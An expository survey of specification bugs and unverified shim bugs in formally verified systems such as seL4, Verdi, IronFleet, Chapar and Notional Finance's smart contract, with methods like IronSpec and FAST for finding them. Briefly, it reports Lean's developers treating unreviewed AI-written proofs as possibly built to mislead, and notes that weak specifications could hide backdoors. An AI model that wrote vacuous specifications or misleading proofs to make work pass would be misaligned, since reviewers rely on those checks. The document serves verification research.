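# Specification bugs in formally verified software, and what they predict about specifications written by language models

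## What a correctness proof covers and what it leaves to trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as a precise written description requires. A proof covers all of a program's inputs, whereas a test suite checks only finitely many, as Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization*. That coverage takes a lot of work. The makers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, spent two person-months turning a prototype into C code and about 20 person-years on the proof, according to Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*. Engineers have therefore mostly used formal verification for programs that much else depends on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

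Verification involves code, a specification, a proof and a checker. The specification states formally what the code must do. The proof shows that the code meets the specification, and the checker, itself a program, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. With proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person supplies the main steps and the software checks them. More automatic tools take code annotated with its specification and generate from it proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true for the code to count as verified. A solver then tries to prove each one.

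### The form of the theorem

Whatever the tool, the finished theorem has this shape:

*If the assumptions hold, every run of the program satisfies the specification.*

*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework for building and verifying distributed systems, programs that run on several machines and cooperate by sending messages. One example is a lock server, which lets many client machines share a lock that no two of them may hold at once. Each run of the system produces a trace, the sequence of inputs and outputs visible from outside. The specification is a condition Φ on traces, which requires that if machine n₁ gets the lock and machine n₂ gets it later, n₁ must have released it in between. The theorem is that Φ(τ) holds for every trace τ that the system can produce under a given model of the network.

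That last phrase contains an environment assumption, a trusted statement about how the network, hardware, language or attacker behaves. The basic version of the lock server assumes that machines never crash and that packets may arrive out of order but never vanish or arrive twice. Suppose client A releases the lock and the network duplicates the release message. A then asks for the lock again and gets it, while client B joins the queue. When the duplicate arrives, the server treats it as a new release and gives the lock to B, so both clients hold it. The proof contains no error, but its theorem doesn't apply to this network because the assumption is false. Most developers would never meet this failure, since the standard internet protocol TCP discards duplicates. Verdi can also add sequence numbers to the packets automatically and carry the proof over to a network that duplicates them.

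The "then" part needs the same scrutiny. A lock server that never grants the lock satisfies Φ on every trace, since no trace contains two grants. Φ is a safety property, which means it rules out bad events. A guarantee that waiting clients eventually get the lock would be a liveness property, and the 2015 version of Verdi did not support liveness proofs.

The specification of a single procedure usually consists of preconditions, which must hold before the code runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has a method that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". Its postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny correctly rejects the method because y might be zero or negative. With the precondition 0 < y, the proof succeeds because Dafny only has to show that x − y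 < x < x + y for all integers x and all positive y. Whoever calls the method must now supply a positive y.

### Too weak and too strong

Even the specification of a simple task like sorting a list can be wrong. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a framework for testing specifications, begins with a sort routine whose only postcondition is that each element of the output is less than or equal to the next. Newcomers to verification often write this specification. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the developer wants [1, 2, 6, 7], but the postcondition also allows [1, 42, 100] and the empty list, which has no neighbouring elements to compare. A one-line program that always returns the empty list therefore passes verification.

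This is a specification bug, which means that the formal statement allows behaviour its authors meant to exclude, or forbids behaviour they meant to allow. A specification is too weak if some wrong program satisfies it, as here. The fix is to add a second postcondition requiring the input and output to be equal as multisets, so that they contain the same elements, each the same number of times, in any order. The counts matter because [1, 2, 2, 6, 7] is wrong even though it is in order and contains the right values.

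A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it rules out correct behaviour. This happens if the developer replaces the second postcondition with "output equals input", comparing the lists position by position. The three versions accept or reject possible outputs for [1, 6, 7, 2] as follows.

| Output | In order | In order, same elements as input | In order, identical to input |
|---|---|---|---|
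| [ ] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 42, 100] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 2, 6, 7] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The last column has no acceptable answer. A developer with a correct sort routine could never complete the proof, and might search the code and the proof for mistakes before suspecting the specification. That wastes time, but the failed proof at least shows that something is wrong. The proof succeeds with the weak version of the specification, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

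Adding a precondition has the opposite effect, because it weakens the specification. If the developer requires the input to be already sorted, a routine that returns its input unchanged can be proved to satisfy even the third version, but callers may not use it on [1, 6, 7, 2]. Goldweber and colleagues count an excessive precondition as a specification bug too.

Experts can also mistake a weak specification for a strong one. Lahiri reports a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays, because no clause requires a common element to appear in the result.

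A proof cannot show that the repaired sorting specification is right, because a proof relates one formal statement to another, and the specification has to match an intention that nobody has written in logic. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a good formal specification and a program that provably meets it. Only the person who made the request can choose between the two readings. A developer may prove the specification against a second, more abstract one, but that proof doesn't show that the second specification matches the intention.

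### Refinement

For large systems, it is often worth adding a simpler abstract model to serve as the specification. A refinement proof then shows that the model allows everything the program can do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used three layers in *seL4*. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread (strand of running code) goes next, shows how the layers differ. In the abstract model, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread, which does nothing. In the middle layer, it picks the thread with the highest priority and rotates among threads of equal priority. The C code implements that rule with queues and pointers. Because the abstract model permits every choice the C code makes, a wide class of properties proved of the model also holds for the C code.

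Taken alone, though, the abstract scheduler would also permit a kernel that ran the idle thread forever. Klein and colleagues left the scheduling policy open on purpose, so this is not a specification bug. But an oversight can produce exactly the same formal text, and a reader can tell the two apart only by knowing what was intended.

Klein and colleagues note that a cynic might say such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They grant that it does not establish that the specification describes what users expect. But they argue that people are more likely to spot mistakes in the abstract model than in the C code, because the model is a third the size and uses simpler concepts. They add that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs, such as crashes and infinite loops inside the kernel. Their reply seems fair, though it depends on somebody reading the model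 carefully.

### What lies outside the proof

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. In Verdi's trusted computing base, Wilcox and colleagues include the specifications, the match between the network model and the physical network, Coq's proof checker, the tool that translates Coq code into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler and runtime. They also include the shim, which is unverified code that connects verified code to the network, disk or operating system. Verdi's shim is OCaml code that sends and receives packets and calls the verified code when a packet arrives.

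*Pre-QED* (2026), which concerns proofs about compiled programs for the RISC-V processor design, lists much the same trusted computing base and divides it into three parts. The first is the exact theorem statement and the test harness that fixes how the program calls its libraries. The second is the formal models of the processor and of Linux processes. The third is the proof checker and the compiler, operating system and hardware it relies on. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote, adds the supply chain, including test data and generated tests.

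The verification boundary is the line between code covered by checked proofs and code that is only trusted. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) points out that every verified system has one and studies what happens when developers do not communicate it clearly. HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of verified source in the language F*, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) by Bhargavan, who worked on the library. A compiler turns these into C and adds 1,800 lines of C stubs, which are small connecting routines. The stubs ship in the same package but have no proof, so they lie outside the boundary. Some developers now mark the boundary in the code itself. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes doing this for parts of SymCrypt, a widely deployed cryptographic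 library, with an attribute named "verify".

Additional verification can reduce what users have to trust. In 2009 the seL4 proof stopped at the C source, so users had to trust the C compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processor types they no longer need to, because an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel against the proved source. Users must still trust about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The seL4 developers think further proofs could in principle remove the need to trust this code too. But they see no way to remove every assumption about the physical world, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and make the model of the machine false.

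The proof itself can also have a gap, because it may rely on axioms, which are statements the proof checker accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually contradictory axioms undermine everything built on them. An extreme case is the axiom behind "sorry", a placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is still missing. This axiom can prove any statement. It doesn't belong in finished work, but it can go unnoticed. Lean's editor shows a double check mark beside a theorem once the checker has accepted it, even if the theorem uses an earlier result that rests on "sorry". To detect this, the reader must run a separate command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

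### Four places where a verified system can fail

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, so any bug in it must lie in its trusted computing base. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), this base may be larger than one would naively expect. Bugs in any other verified system must also lie in its trusted computing base, provided that the base includes the specification and the proof checker.

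The first thing a correctness proof leaves to trust is the stated property. Code can meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification for a sort routine requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns the empty list meets it.

Failures can also come from the surrounding code. A shim may pass the verified part half a message, or apply the same message twice, and the verified part then computes correctly from the wrong input. Ji's list of six points at which false assurance can enter a verification project does not include the shim. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, gave the shim its own category when they classified the bugs they had found in three such systems.

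A correctness proof also depends on assumptions about the language and the machine. Every proof about a C program uses a formal account of what C code means, and every proof about a kernel uses a model of the processor. If either differs from what real compilers and chips do, the proof may not hold for the program when it runs.

Finally, users must trust the checking itself. The tool may contain a bug, the translation of the code into the tool's language may change its meaning, or the proof may rest on an axiom that nobody examined. Lean's developers ask users to distinguish honest mistakes from proofs built to mislead, and they place unreviewed proofs by AI systems in the second category. For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends a program that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and, in its strictest mode, runs the proof through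 several independently written checkers. Even with these checks, it lists human error in the trusted copy among the remaining risks.

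## Specifications that allow wrong programs

People have worried that a proof might establish the wrong property since at least 1985, when Kemmerer published *Testing Formal Specifications to Detect Design Errors*. He proposed running a specification on symbolic inputs and comparing the outcome with the requirements written in English, according to Goldweber and colleagues, who found nearly forty years later that developers still mostly relied on reading their specifications carefully. The usual defence of this practice, similar to the one for seL4, is that a specification is short enough for a person to check by eye. Careful readers, many of them experts, missed the bugs in this section.

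### A guarantee missing from IronFleet

Fonseca and colleagues found two specification bugs in the three verified distributed systems they studied. One was in IronFleet, which includes a verified library for replicated state machines. A replicated state machine keeps copies of a service, such as a counter, on several servers and makes the servers behave like one, so the service survives a crash.

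IronFleet's specification didn't require protection against duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply can't tell whether the server crashed before or after carrying out its request, so it sends the request again. The network may also duplicate a packet. If the request is to add one to a counter, a server that carries out both copies will add two. Libraries of this kind usually prevent this by having each client number its requests, so that servers can detect requests they have already handled. IronFleet's code did this too.

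To demonstrate the gap, Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines of the implementation, and the program still verified. They also combined the specification with that of the example counter that comes with IronFleet, and proved that the combined specification allows the counter to reach any value after a single operation.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once, but they disputed that this was a bug. IronFleet was meant to provide linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to take effect at one instant between the client's request and the reply. Clients then see the results they would get from a single server that handles one operation at a time. The developers said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include exactly-once behaviour.

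Whether a run is linearizable depends on what counts as one operation. Suppose a client makes one call to add one to a counter, and the counter goes from 0 to 2. If the client's call is the operation, the run is not linearizable, because a single server handling that call once would reach 1. If every copy of the call that arrives counts as a separate operation, the same run is linearizable.

The developers also said that they had known about the omission, and that the application running on top of the library could detect duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. By their account, the specification allows nothing they meant to exclude, so it has no bug in the strict sense. Fonseca and colleagues, who did not find the omission obvious at first, still count it as a bug because applications generally expect exactly-once behaviour from such a library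 and can give wrong results without it. Even if the developers are right that it is not strictly a bug, a programmer who read "linearizable" could easily have relied on a guarantee that the proof never covered.

### Checks that cannot fail

The other bug was in Chapar, a verified key-value database that stores values under names and copies them between servers. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, meaning a client that can see an effect can also see its cause. Its developers also checked client programs with a model checker, a tool that explores a program's possible runs.

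In one of these programs, a client stores a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it finds that text, reads the photo. Causal consistency requires the photo to be there, so the program should report a fault if the photo is empty. Instead, it reported a fault if the post was empty. This check ran only when the post contained "Uploaded", so it could never fail. The program had no other check for causal consistency, so it would have passed on a store that delivered posts without their photos. Fonseca and colleagues fixed it by replacing one variable name with another, and Chapar's developers agreed to apply the change.

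Neither bug made the existing servers give wrong answers. A check that could not fail did more harm at Notional Finance. Goldweber and colleagues recount that in January 2022, Notional Finance found a vulnerability in its smart contract, a blockchain program that handles money. The contract had passed verification and was already in use, but it allowed double spending, or using the same funds twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, meaning that it held whatever the program did, so the proof succeeded despite the flaw. Manual inspection had missed the problem. Kirstein calls the rule "a tautological invariant" in the title of a post-mortem.

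This is the clearest example in this section of a weak specification hiding a real fault in running code. Faults in smart contracts are also hard to fix, since developers generally can't change a contract once it is on the blockchain. The incident led Certora, whose verification tool checks smart contracts, to look for ways to add testing to the verification process.

### Ten bugs in six systems

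Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec to make the search for such bugs more systematic. They tried it on 14 Dafny specifications. Eight were examples with artificial bugs, used to check the method. The other six came from real open-source systems, and each had at least one specification bug. The systems' developers confirmed all ten bugs.

| System | Purpose | Bugs | What first pointed to them |
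|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | decides whether a logical formula can be true | 2 | automatic check of inputs and outputs |
| Eth2.0 | formal specification of the Ethereum 2.0 blockchain | 1 | automatic check of inputs and outputs |
| AWS Encryption SDK | encrypts and decrypts data | 2 | automatic check of inputs and outputs |
| QBFT | lets machines agree on the next block of a blockchain | 3 | small proofs about examples |
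| Distributed Validator | divides the duties of one Ethereum validator among several machines | 1 | small changes to the specification |
| daisy-nfsd | serves files over a network | 1 | small changes to the specification |

Six systems are too few to show how common such bugs are. But the researchers had no special knowledge of these systems, and they often needed only hours to find a bug. They found one in daisy-nfsd one to two hours after first opening the code.

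The automatic check is a simple program of about 300 lines that tests whether each method's postconditions mention its inputs and outputs, without running any proof. If no postcondition depends on any input, something is almost certainly missing, as with the sorting routine that may return an empty list. If the postconditions cover only part of the output, the gap may be harmless, so a person has to investigate.

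The most serious warning came from TrueSat. Its specification for the method that constructs a formula had no postcondition that depended on the input, so a version that ignored the input would have verified. The other four bugs in this group came from weaker warnings. In each case the method returned a structure with many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them, so a program that set the other fields incorrectly could still have verified.

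Two of these four were in the AWS Encryption SDK, whose verified Dafny version developers use as a reference for building versions in other languages. The postconditions of its top-level Encrypt and Decrypt methods did not constrain the result enough. The methods they call also have postconditions, but the library did not export these, so they did not constrain what a caller of Encrypt or Decrypt would receive. Either method would have passed verification even if it returned a single zero byte for every message.

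The real Encrypt and Decrypt don't do this. In all five cases that the automatic check uncovered, the code appeared to be correct, but the specification would also have allowed incorrect code. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed these bugs by deliberately writing wrong versions of the code and showing that the proofs still passed.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a verified property only if developers make two mistakes, one in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier. They think this redundancy helps explain why they found no errors in the distributed protocols themselves, even though such errors are common in unverified systems.

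However, the protection is weaker for later versions of the code. Goldweber and colleagues note that a faulty update would pass the same proof. A programmer making that update may well be less careful than the original developers, because the proof is supposed to catch mistakes. Ji adds that a malicious developer could hide a backdoor in behaviour that the specification does not constrain.

### Attacker models with errors that cancel out

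The three QBFT bugs are harder to see because they concern an assumption about the environment. QBFT lets machines agree on the next block even if some of them are malicious. Its specification contains one safety property, blockchain consistency, and a model of the environment, including the network and the attacker. The attacker model describes which messages malicious machines can send.

The attacker model is one of the theorem's assumptions. If it rules out something real attackers can do, the theorem is easier to prove but covers fewer real attacks. Goldweber and colleagues call such a model too strong, and it weakens the theorem in the same way as an excessive precondition.

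To test the model, they wrote small proofs about particular situations. The tester describes a case that the specification should allow or reject, and uses Dafny to try to prove that it does. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the specification differs from what the tester expected, and somebody has to work out which is wrong.

In QBFT, machines approve a block by adding signatures called commit seals, and the block becomes final once a large enough group of machines, called a quorum, has signed it. A real attacker who receives a message containing seals can copy them into any other message. The model allowed this for only some types of message. For example, an attacker in the model who received a proposal containing a block and a quorum of seals could not copy both into a message announcing a new block.

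The model also let an attacker put an honest machine's seal in a proposal without having received that seal. This amounts to forging a signature, which no real attacker should be able to do. In a related bug, the function that creates a new block had a specification but no code, and the specification was so loose that an honest machine could immediately propose a block with a full quorum of seals already attached.

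The errors masked one another because the model let forged seals appear in a proposal but stopped the attacker from moving them to a message where they would do damage. When Goldweber and colleagues allowed the attacker to forward seals freely, as a real attacker could, the proof for the whole system failed. They then constructed a run that violated the system's safety property. That run depends on the forged seals, so it shows a fault in the model, not a practical attack on QBFT. Still, the original proof had succeeded partly for the wrong reason, and the developers could not have learned this from its success.

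The Distributed Validator protocol had a similar problem. In this protocol, a group of machines acts as one Ethereum validator and signs statements about blocks, called attestations. The group must never sign attestations that the network would penalise. This time, mutation testing provided the clue. IronSpec makes a small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and discards the result if it is equivalent to the original or weaker. Otherwise, it reruns the existing proof. If the proof still passes, the program satisfies a requirement that the original specification did not impose, and a person must decide whether the difference matters.

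IronSpec made 110 such changes to the rules for what an attacker can do in the Distributed Validator protocol, and reported seven that survived. One was harmless. Three pointed to messages that the attacker should have been able to send but couldn't, much as in QBFT. The other three showed that the rules underspecified which attestations an attacker can create, and Goldweber and colleagues constructed an example in which this gap could lead to a safety violation. The surviving changes also made the search much easier, because the researchers could study a single clause instead of the whole 22-line rule.

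In mutation testing of QBFT and the Distributed Validator protocol, every surviving mutation was in the description of the environment. The testing found nothing wrong with the main safety properties. A reviewer with little time would probably read the safety property first, but in these two systems it would have been better to start with the description of the environment.

The daisy-nfsd bug was in the requirements on the server. The specifications for reading a file's attributes and for writing to a file both allowed a server that always returned an error. The flaw resembles the one that allows a lock server never to grant a lock. A file server has to be able to report errors, such as when the disk is full, so the specification needs to state when an error is acceptable. The developers already knew about this weakness but agreed that it was subtle.

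### Blind spots exposed by changing the code

A specification can also be tested by changing the program. Ji did this with a tool called FAST, which makes a small change to verified code and then tries to verify the result against the original specification. Suppose a function should add one to every number in a list, and the specification requires each number in the output to be one more than the number at the same position in the input. A version that also deletes the last number will pass, because the specification does not require the two lists to have the same length.

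A changed program can pass verification without the specification having a bug, because the specification may leave a choice open on purpose, as seL4's does for scheduling. FAST therefore also runs the project's ordinary tests. If a changed program passes verification but fails a test, someone on the project wanted behaviour that the specification does not require.

Ji first applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, a payment system built from smart contracts, with about 2,000 lines of core code. FAST found 404 places where it could change the code, and 16 changed versions still verified. Thirteen of these exposed omissions in the specification, which have all since been fixed. Of the other three, one did not change the program's behaviour, and two changed it in ways the specification was meant to allow.

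After each transaction, Diem's code adds 1 to the account's sequence number, but the specification didn't require the number to change. When FAST replaced the 1 with a 0, the code still verified. With that error, an attacker might be able to resubmit an old transaction and have it accepted (a replay attack). A unit test caught the change, and adding one postcondition fixed the specification.

Not all 13 changes were this dangerous. In one, FAST altered the exchange rate that the code sets when it registers a dollar-based coin, and the altered code passed both the proof and the tests. This alarmed Ji until it turned out that the system no longer used that rate. Tests caught eight of the 13 changes, four of them only after the project had added more automated testing. The other five passed both the proof and the tests.

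The second target was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. FAST found 6,772 places to change, too many to try every combination, so it kept the changed versions that seemed closest to passing verification and altered those further. After 72 hours, it had 348 changed versions that passed verification. Ji examined 22 of them, giving priority to those that failed tests. Fifteen had failed a test, six had passed because no test exercised the changed code, and one differed in a way the specification deliberately allowed. Ji counts the first two groups as 21 confirmed blind spots.

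In one of the 21, the original code checks that a pointer is not null before using it. FAST reversed this check. The new version would crash if it reached that point with the rest of the condition satisfied, yet it passed both the proof and the tests. In another, a function checks that a block of memory is valid before filling it with zeros. Two changes together made the check succeed for any block, and this version also passed.

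The Diem evidence is stronger than the s2n evidence. Diem's developers changed the specification in response to all 13 reports, which is good evidence that they had meant to exclude the behaviour. When Ji finished the thesis, the s2n team had acknowledged all the reports but had not yet released patches. Because Ji chose mainly versions that had failed tests, the result of 21 out of 22 cannot be extrapolated to the other 326. FAST may also miss gaps. A proof about a loop usually needs hints that match the code, so a changed program may fail verification only because its hints are out of date.

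Inexperience does not explain these omissions. Ji and Xu report in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that dedicated teams with years of training in formal methods wrote the specifications for both projects.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the same idea to 794 Dafny files in *MutDafny*. They studied 24 closely and found five weak specifications. Language models had generated four of those five programs, so only the fifth is evidence about human projects. The fifth program inserts a value into a binary search tree, a structure that keeps values in order. Its postconditions require the result to be a valid search tree but don't require it to contain the new value. A method that returned the old tree unchanged would therefore verify.

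In the study, one person spent eight hours examining 284 changed programs that had passed verification. Of these, 77 exposed one of the five weak specifications, 50 remained unclear, and 157 behaved exactly like the original, so examining them revealed nothing about the specification.

### Running old proofs through new tools

A team can also look for mistakes by checking the same specifications with a different tool. Priya, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) with aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that other Amazon software depends on. Amazon's engineers had written its specifications in C, like the library itself, so that ordinary developers could read and maintain them. Each specification is part of a "unit proof", a short program that sets up the inputs, states the preconditions, calls one function and checks the postconditions. A tool called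 CBMC then searches for any input that satisfies the preconditions but breaks a postcondition.

Over about a year, Priya and colleagues adapted all 169 unit proofs to a second tool and 153 of them to a third. This exposed some hidden dependence on CBMC. For example, one unit proof declared a list and an index without giving them values. CBMC treats such variables as if they could hold any value, which is what the engineers wanted, but reading them has no defined meaning in standard C. Other tools need an explicit instruction to consider every value.

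Priya and colleagues found no new bugs in the library, but they found multiple errors in the specifications. Their reports led Amazon to review its existing unit proofs on a large scale, and Amazon found and fixed many similar problems. These errors had survived even though Amazon's published method already recommended reviewing specifications and measuring how much of the code each proof exercised.

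### Which bugs a reader could see

The faults fall into four groups, according to what went wrong in the specification. They differ in how much a reader would need to know to find them.

| Fault | Examples | What a reader needs besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted outputs | TrueSat, Eth2.0, AWS Encryption SDK, Diem's sequence number | a list of what the code returns or changes |
| Omitted properties | IronFleet, daisy-nfsd | an idea of the missing property |
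| Vacuous checks | Chapar, Notional Finance | nothing |
| Wrong attacker models | QBFT, Distributed Validator | knowledge of what real attackers can do |

A reader can detect a vacuous check from the text alone. Even someone who doesn't know how Chapar's store works can see that its check will never fail by comparing it with the condition just above. Yet people missed both examples, including the one at Notional Finance, where money was at stake. Readers who expect a rule to be meaningful may read it as the author intended and overlook the mistake.

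Many omitted outputs are nearly as easy to find, because a method's declaration lists what it returns. A short program could therefore flag five of them. The omission of Diem's sequence number is harder to find because the number is a stored value, and a reader has to know from the code or the design that the function should update it.

A specification can omit a property even if every line in it is correct. Nothing in IronFleet's specification was false, for example, and a reader would notice the gap only if they were already thinking about duplicate requests. Changing the code can help people find such omissions because it gives them a specific wrong program to consider. Recognising that a counter should not add two is easier than thinking of every property a counter should have.

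Reading the specification alone is least useful for finding mistakes in attacker models. To find the QBFT bugs, a reader had to know that anyone can copy a signature but nobody should be able to forge one, and check the rules for each type of message against this. Correcting only one of the mistakes made the proof fail, which might well have led a developer to conclude that the correction was wrong and restore the original rule.

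## Bugs in the unverified code around verified distributed systems

A verified server can have a faultless specification and still depend on ordinary code to read packets and write files. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in code of this kind. Besides the two specification bugs, in IronFleet and Chapar, they found three bugs in verification tools and 11 in shims, which makes 16 in all. (One sentence of their study gives four tool bugs, but they list and describe three.)

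### Eight months with three systems

The researchers chose three systems that were at the forefront of verification at the time.

| System | What it runs | What its developers set out to prove | Proof tool | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | replicated state machine using the MultiPaxos protocol | linearizability, and that the system eventually responds | Dafny | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# |
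| Verdi | replicated state machine using the Raft protocol | linearizability | Coq | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |
| Chapar | key-value database using two published algorithms | causal consistency, for servers and client programs | Coq | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |

MultiPaxos and Raft are protocols that let a group of servers with a leader agree on the order of clients' requests even if some servers crash. Verdi and Chapar both run as OCaml code that Coq generates, with a handwritten shim. Of the three systems, only Verdi saves its data to disk so that a crashed server can recover.

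Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They tested their suspicions with a fuzzer, a tool that exposed the systems to unusual conditions by reordering and duplicating packets, cutting disk writes short, and making operating system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked the three systems for bugs that people had reported in unverified systems. The search took more than eight months. They reported every bug to the developers except two that Verdi's developers had already fixed. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof tools.

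Eight of the 11 shim bugs were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet had none, and Fonseca and colleagues note that it also had the fewest unverified components. IronFleet's developers proved its behaviour correct down to the bytes of each network packet, even on a network that may drop, reorder or duplicate packets. They also proved that every message fits into one packet. Several of the bugs in Verdi and Chapar involve these same properties.

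Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang, which is a serious failure in systems meant to keep a service available.

### A duplicate packet in Chapar

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simple internet protocol that may lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case with three clients, A, B and C, each connected to a different server:

1. A stores "NA" under the name "key".
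2. A replaces it with "Request".
3. B reads "key", gets "Request", and stores "Reply" under "key-effect".
4. The network delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1 to C's server.
5. C reads "key-effect" and gets "Reply".
6. C reads "key" and gets "NA".

C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which causal consistency forbids. To prevent this, Chapar attaches to each update a record of the updates it depends on, and a server applies the update only after applying all of those. This check stops an update from being applied too early, but not too late. By step 4, C's server has already applied everything the "NA" update depends on, so the duplicate passes the check and overwrites "Request".

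Chapar's developers proved the algorithm correct assuming a reliable network, which UDP does not provide. Chapar's servers never resend an update, so if a packet is lost, clients of the server that missed it never see that update. The dependency check can then hold back later updates as well.

### A second command inside a name in Verdi

Verdi's clients send commands as text, with spaces and newlines separating the parts. Unverified code at each end converts between the commands and this text. The code did not escape spaces or newlines inside a client's data, meaning that it did not mark them as part of the data.

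Fonseca and colleagues stored "value1", "value2" and "value3" under "key1", "key2" and "key3". They then requested the value for a key whose name was "key1" followed by a newline and the text of a command to read "key2". The server treated this single request as two commands and sent two replies.

The client expected one reply to each request and had no other way to match replies to requests. When a request got two replies, the client accepted the first and left the second waiting, so from then on it was one reply behind. When the researchers asked for "key1", they received the leftover reply, "value2". They then received "value1" for "key2" and "value2" for "key3".

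The verified code correctly carried out every command it received. It relied on the shim to pass on only commands that clients had issued, and a client could break that assumption by putting a newline in a name. Some such names crashed the server instead. If an application lets strangers choose names, they could use this bug to run commands that the application was not designed to offer. The fix is to escape the special characters or to send the length of each argument before its contents.

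### A snapshot deleted too early

To survive crashes, a Verdi server records each event in a log on disk. After every 1,000 events, it saves a snapshot of its whole state so it can clear the log. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, then delete the old one, then clear the log.

Verdi's shim emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If the server crashed between these two steps, it lost both. It could not rebuild its state from the log, which contained only the events since the old snapshot.

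The shim's developers had assumed that a crash could not interrupt this series of disk operations, but a machine can lose power between any two of them. Fonseca and colleagues rate this bug as more serious than a related one in which a crash leaves a half-written entry at the end of the log. That entry makes the server crash on every restart, but an administrator who works out the cause can remove the entry without losing anything.

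A third bug in the recovery code made the server treat any failure to open its snapshot as if no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail for temporary reasons, such as having too many files open. In one test, servers restarted after such an error and, without any warning, answered clients as if nothing had happened before the crash.

### A stack overflow in code generated from verified source

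After a Verdi server has been offline, the leader has to send it the log entries it missed. Fonseca and colleagues found three limits as they increased the number of missed requests.

When the returning server was about 200 requests behind, the leader's message was too big for the server's buffer, and the server crashed. At about 2,500 requests, the message exceeded the largest size UDP allows, and the leader handled the resulting error badly and stopped answering clients. These were the two bugs Verdi's developers had already dealt with on their own, although their repair for the second only improved the error handling, and the leader still could not send such a large message. With the repairs in place, the researchers tried a server more than 500,000 requests behind, and the leader crashed.

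The cause was a function called findGtIndex, which Coq had generated from verified code. It collects the log entries above a given number. For each one, the function calls itself on the rest of the log and, when that call returns, puts the entry at the front of the result. The computer tracks unfinished calls in a limited area of memory called the stack, and half a million entries create enough unfinished calls to overflow it.

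The function returns the right list whenever it finishes. But Verdi's proof does not cover memory use, so it implicitly assumes that the stack is large enough. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a returning server could crash every server in turn and bring down the whole service. They expected the bug to be hard to fix, because a fix would require reasoning about memory while generating code from the verified source.

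They list this as a shim bug and attribute it to the runtime, the software that runs the generated OCaml program. That is defensible, but it stretches the category, because the line that crashed is in verified code.

### A library that kept half a message

The hardest of these bugs to foresee was in Chapar and came from OCaml's standard library. Chapar's servers sent messages using a library function that converts each message into bytes piece by piece and collects the bytes in a buffer. If a message was too large for UDP, sending failed, but the first part of the message stayed in the buffer. The next message went out with this fragment in front of it.

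Fonseca and colleagues built a case in which the fragment and the next message combined into a packet with a valid format. Other servers accepted the packet and stored data that no client had sent. In simpler cases, servers silently lost requests.

The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues reported it to OCaml's developers, who confirmed the problem and began discussing fixes. One proposal was to check a message's length before sending it, but this would not help when sending failed for another reason. Since many verified systems use OCaml, Fonseca and colleagues thought others might have the same fault.

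### No bugs in the protocols

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their distributed protocols. This is impressive because such protocols are hard to implement. Programmers must allow for every combination of server crashes and late messages.

To see where bugs occur without verification, the researchers collected confirmed bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four widely known systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They left out minor bugs and those that did not affect correct behaviour. Of the remaining 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with eight in Cassandra, two in etcd, and one each in LogCabin and ZooKeeper. The largest groups were 230 bugs in the code that stores data on a single machine and 160 in management tools.

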